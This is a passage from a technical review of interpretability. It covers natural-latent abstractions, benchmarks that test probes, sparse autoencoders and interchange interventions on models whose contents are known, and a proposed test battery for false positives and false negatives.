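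Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two patches of the gear, and each shows the gear's speed and some jiggling specific to that patch. The speed meets both conditions. The speed together with the first patch's jiggling still mediates but isn't redundant, because the second patch doesn't reveal that jiggling. Whether the gear is turning at all is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the patches still share information about its exact speed. The conditions therefore rule out both finer and coarser summaries, whereas with probing, the researcher has to choose the level of detail.

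The two conditions also guarantee that two systems can translate between their summaries. In the simplest case, let $\Lambda$ mediate between two parts, meaning that the parts are independent once we know $\Lambda$, and let $\Gamma$ be a second summary that can be computed exactly from either part alone. Given $\Lambda$, the value of $\Gamma$ computed from one part is independent of the value computed from the other. But the two values are always equal, so $\Gamma$ can't vary once $\Lambda$ is known, which means that $\Lambda$ determines $\Gamma$. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other.

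### From the definition to a real network

The most detailed critique of the programme, *Natural Abstractions* (2023) by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, predates this paper. They checked the programme's theorems and objected that these use mutual information, which ignores how a network encodes information. Two networks could therefore have the "same" abstraction even if no practical method could translate one version into the other. Usable information addresses this problem for probes, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that a similar theory might help here, possibly with significant changes.

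They also point out that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy disappears. The conditions in *Natural Latents* also depend on this choice, since they start from a given $X_1$ and $X_2$. In a maze, the parts could be cells, moments in time or readings from different sensors, and the definition doesn't specify which to use.

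Other objections concern the gap between the theorems and everyday abstractions. Several results hold only at infinite distance, where even an everyday abstraction like the speed of a gear would be an irrelevant detail. The theorems Jenner and colleagues examined don't prove that the summaries are small, as Wentworth has accepted, or that they form a discrete set instead of blending into each other. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis itself and overlaps substantially with an earlier essay that called natural abstractions observer-dependent. The planning results of Li, Cao and Cheung give this view some support, because the information their models kept depended on the goal as well as the environment. The hypothesis is partly compatible with those results, since it only requires that systems learn subsets of the same summaries.

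Redundant information is also hard to compute, because finding it by brute force requires the joint distribution of all the variables. For 20 patches with 10 possible states each, a table of that distribution has $10^{20}$ entries, and language models have thousands of activations per token at each layer. Wentworth's theorems were partly meant to make this tractable, but Jenner and colleagues noted that there had been no major empirical test almost two years after he announced the project.

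Wentworth had run some small experiments, which he describes in the discussion under his proposal for the pragmascope. In one, he compared what two networks had learned about handwritten digits. A handful of images that the networks got wrong, or barely right, dominated the result, and the effect he had predicted mattered little. A rougher test on networks that generate images went better. When two of them produced nearly the same picture, the ways it could change were largely the same in both, and distant parts of a picture depended on the same few inputs. But he says this test revealed little about the networks' internals.

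*Natural Latents* lets us check a proposed summary exactly, given the variables and their joint distribution. It doesn't specify which activations of a trained network to treat as the variables, or how to search them for new summaries. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth's first step is still to clear up the basic confusions about agency and abstraction well enough to do interpretability that generalises robustly.

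## Testing a measurement method on models whose contents are known

Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model represents, so if a new measure and a linear probe give different results, researchers can't check which is wrong. They therefore test measures on models whose contents they fixed in advance. For these models, a *false positive* is a report of a variable that the model doesn't have, and a *false negative* is a failure to report one that it does have. Garg's meta-analysis transformers come close to being such models because their data have exact reference points, but nobody chose what the transformers would represent.

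### Networks compiled from a program

The surest way to know what a network computes is to write the program it runs. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks. The compiler stores the marks and the fraction at known places in the activations, so if a measurement method fails to detect the marks, that result is a false negative.

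A false positive is also easy to produce. The program never computes the *number* of x's, but if every test text has 20 tokens and the probe reads the last token, the number is 20 times the fraction, so a linear probe predicts it perfectly. Testing on texts of different lengths would expose the mistake.

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs and the transformers compiled from them. These transformers are unusual, though, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they show no superposition. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that the features' directions overlap.

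### Networks trained to put a variable in a chosen place

To get networks that look more natural but still follow a known algorithm, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers for *InterpBench*, 85 of them on algorithms from compiled programs. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component, such as an attention head, and trained the network until an interchange intervention on that component changed the output exactly as the algorithm implies.

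That alone leaves a loophole. Suppose the algorithm computes $3x+2$, and the network adds up three components:

$$\underbrace{(3x+2)}_{\text{assigned}}+\underbrace{x}_{\text{unassigned}}+\underbrace{(-x)}_{\text{unassigned}} .$$

Swapping the first component always gives the right answer, because the other two cancel out. But swapping only the second changes the output, although it should have no effect. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped unassigned components during training and penalised any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both swap tests on all validation inputs.

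The answer key covers only what the network *uses*. An unassigned component may still contain the variable, as long as the output doesn't depend on it. A probe can correctly show that the variable is decodable there, but concluding that the network uses it there would be a false positive. The key may also have small errors, because setting unassigned components to zero, a cruder edit, sometimes changed the output.

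Gupta and colleagues used these 16 networks to compare five methods for finding the connections that matter to a task. Two of these were ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which learns what parts to keep. ACDC did clearly better ($p\approx0.0004$), whereas an earlier comparison on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand had not shown which of the two was better. However, training had left the networks with very small gradients, which may have hurt the methods that rely on gradients, including subnetwork probing. One gradient method that averages over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

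A later test gave interventions a much worse result. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. Testing each connection with an exact swap gave an AUROC of 0.28 for telling true connections from false ones. Random scores gave 0.44, and the best gradient approximation gave 0.81. Yet on GPT-2, whose true circuit is unknown, exact swaps did best on the benchmark's substitute measure, which is how well the selected connections reproduce the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran the slow exact method on too few examples, and note that testing connections one at a time can mispredict what happens when several change together. One network is little evidence for ranking the methods, but the reversal is a good reason to test them on models whose circuits are known.

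### Features planted in the activations

A third approach does without a network and generates the activations directly. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation vector is

$$h=\sum_i c_i\,d_i+b,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant offset, and $c_i$ is zero unless the feature is active. About 34 features are active at a time. Some tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a parent feature, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog".

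Linear probes beat sparse autoencoders here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored both with F1, which is high only if a detector misses few active features and raises few false alarms. The logistic regression probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, and the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. The probes had a large advantage because they trained on the correct labels for each feature. The autoencoders had to discover features without labels and had room for only a quarter of them. The result doesn't show that the probes avoid confounds, because the test data have the same correlations as the training data.

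Planting features also lets researchers check whether an autoencoder has found the right features, which the usual reconstruction score doesn't measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three types of autoencoder reconstructed 67 to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one setting, so recovery was possible. In a real language model, researchers would have had only the reconstruction score, which would have seemed acceptable.

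*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted features to test the benchmarks. Its 92 classification tasks involve detecting whether a feature, or a combination of two or three, is active. Some tasks use features that the autoencoder lacks the capacity to represent, and a sound benchmark should give the autoencoder lower scores on those tasks.

### The puzzle of the eighth feature

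All of these planted features are linear, which suits linear probes. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition, used a network that reads a short text and predicts eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions a food or is phrased as a question. At one layer, seven of the properties are represented linearly and one is not. Entrants had to identify the nonlinear one, explain its geometry and then train a network with an even stranger representation.

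The published solutions agree that the eighth property is whether the text mentions a country. In one of them, linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for the other seven properties but only 0.487 for this one, while a small nonlinear probe reached 0.987. The network stores "country" along almost the same direction as "food", roughly like this:

| | Mentions a country | Doesn't mention a country |
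|---|---|---|
| Mentions a food | +1 | +3 |
| Doesn't mention a food | −1 | −3 |

The coordinate's sign gives the food, and its distance from zero gives the country. Both country classes have an average of zero, so there is no difference in means for a linear probe to use, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. In the real network, the squared coordinate alone had an AUROC of 0.976 for "country". Food and country were independent in the data, so a correlation between them can't explain this score.

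Other solvers described the code as a distance from the centre of a plane, or as an exclusive-or with food. These describe much the same arrangement. One solver also tested whether the network uses this code by moving activations towards or away from the centre. Moving them inwards flipped the network's answer about countries from no to yes 82% of the time, and moving them outwards flipped it from yes to no 99% of the time. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases.

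A researcher who ran a linear probe on this layer alone would report a false negative. Probing the neighbouring layers would have revealed the mistake, because linear accuracy was 99% one layer earlier, 43% at this layer and 96% one layer later. Since layers can't add information, the high accuracy one layer later proves that this layer also contained the information.

### Benchmarks on real language models

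When a language model wasn't built to run a known algorithm, a benchmark has to test methods against a hypothesis about what the model computes. Mueller and colleagues write down an algorithm that the model might follow and score a method by its interchange intervention accuracy. In one task, the algorithm adds two-digit numbers and carries the one. If the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, replaces the carry in 17 + 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

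The table shows this accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B as a percentage averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps coordinates after a learned rotation. The three methods below it learn which neurons, sparse autoencoder features or principal components to swap. The top row comes from a follow-up competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

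| Method | Position of the right option | City's continent | City's country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS with nonlinear training | 81 | 83 | 70 | not reported |
| DAS | 77 | 75 | 58 | 54 |
| Neurons | 66 | 68 | 53 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 | 64 | 50 | 38 |
| Principal components | 53 | 62 | 48 | 37 |
| All activations at once | 46 | 53 | 47 | 35 |

Interchange methods that learn a rotation, such as DAS, rank first, and autoencoder features do worse than plain neurons. Other benchmarks gave similar results. A variant of DAS did best in *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the city questions, and simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at steering in *AxBench* (2025). DAS has an advantage, though, because it is trained to maximise the score that the benchmark reports. The table doesn't include linear probes, so the evidence gives two partial rankings,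 with probes above autoencoders on planted features and DAS above autoencoders in language models.

The benchmark can detect one kind of false positive. Half of the swaps in the city task shouldn't change the answer, so a method that transfers too much scores badly, as the bottom row shows. But the benchmark can't detect when a map computes the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter and colleagues got near-perfect scores with such maps even on random networks, and Arad and colleagues warn that the winning nonlinear method might also find variables that the model lacks. Such a method scores well on the benchmark because every variable tested is supposed to be present.

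False negatives are just as hard to identify. On Gemma 2 2B, every method scored at chance on the carry variable. Mueller and colleagues say the model may lack this variable or encode it nonlinearly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with four-digit sums. Its DAS search for a carry had the predicted effect in 1 of 64 test pairs (1.6%) for one version of a model and 8 of 64 (12.5%) for another. Running the same search on a network built to compute a carry would at least show whether the method can find one when it is there.

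### Do constructed models resemble real ones?

The main objection is that a method that works on small or artificial models may not work on the models people care about. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises this objection for compiled transformers. Trained transformers with known contents are closer to natural networks, with similar weights and behaviour when ACDC removes parts of them, but each performs only one small task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate.

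They reply that the tests set a minimum standard, because a sparse autoencoder that fails on data that perfectly fit its assumptions is very unlikely to work on a real model. Gupta and colleagues defend their networks in a similar way. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but a method that passes may still fail on a real model. Some failures are also artefacts, as the tiny gradients may have been. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their comparison because their networks have too few features to test them fairly.

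Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that their artificial data reproduce several known results from language models. For instance, the type of autoencoder that is best at probing is poor at reconstruction in both. This makes it more plausible that rankings on artificial data carry over to language models, at least for sparse autoencoders. The support is weaker for a new kind of measure, because there are no known results for the artificial data to reproduce.

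The puzzle's hidden feature may be the least realistic of these constructions. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. Hiding a feature from linear probes can also be difficult. One puzzle entrant tried to store sentiment as a ring inside a layer shared with other features, and a linear probe on the full layer still read it with 93% accuracy. But most searches in language models have used linear maps, which would miss a purely nonlinear variable, so the failure to find one is weak evidence that such variables are rare.

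### A test battery

Any proposed measure should be tested on at least four cases. In the table, $y$ is the target, $c$ is a confound that agrees with $y$ on 95% of inputs, and $z$ and $s$ are independent of $y$, $c$ and each other. All four variables take the values $\pm1$ equally often. Each network has two activations.

| Case | Activations | Output | Right answer | Linear probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
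| Present variable | $y,\;z$ | $y$ | represented and used | 1.00 |
| Absent variable with a strong correlate | $c,\;z$ | $c$ | neither | 0.95 |
| Present but unused | $y,\;z$ | $z$ | represented, not used | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear variable | $s(2-y),\;z$ | $y$ | represented and used | 0.50 |

The probe can't distinguish the first case from the third, and it scores far higher on the absent variable than on the nonlinear one. In a real test, the builder would also rotate the activations at random, so that no variable has its own coordinate, and would vary the noise and the strength of the correlation. A measure that always returns "represented" is right in three of the four cases, so the builder should count false positives and false negatives separately.

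Interchange interventions do better but not perfectly. Swapping the first activation correctly changes the output in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the third. In the nonlinear case, the swap transfers both $y$ and $s$, and no rotation can separate them. For the absent variable, the results of random swaps match the hypothesis "the network outputs $y$" 95% of the time. The common precaution of discarding inputs that the model gets wrong, which Mueller and colleagues take, makes this worse. It is sensible for studying how a model succeeds, but if the task here is to report $y$, the network is wrong exactly where $y$ and $c$ disagree, so discarding those inputs raises the agreement to 100%.

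Constructing a variable that a model's activations don't contain takes some care, because a trained transformer's activations nearly always determine its input and therefore contain, in some form, anything that follows from it. One solution is to take a property that the model clearly represents, such as whether a sentence is a question, copy its labels and flip 5% of them at random. Nothing in the activations can predict the flips, so a measure that reports the new label as represented in its own right has produced a false positive. This test doesn't require a constructed network, so researchers can also run it on a frontier model if they have access to its activations.
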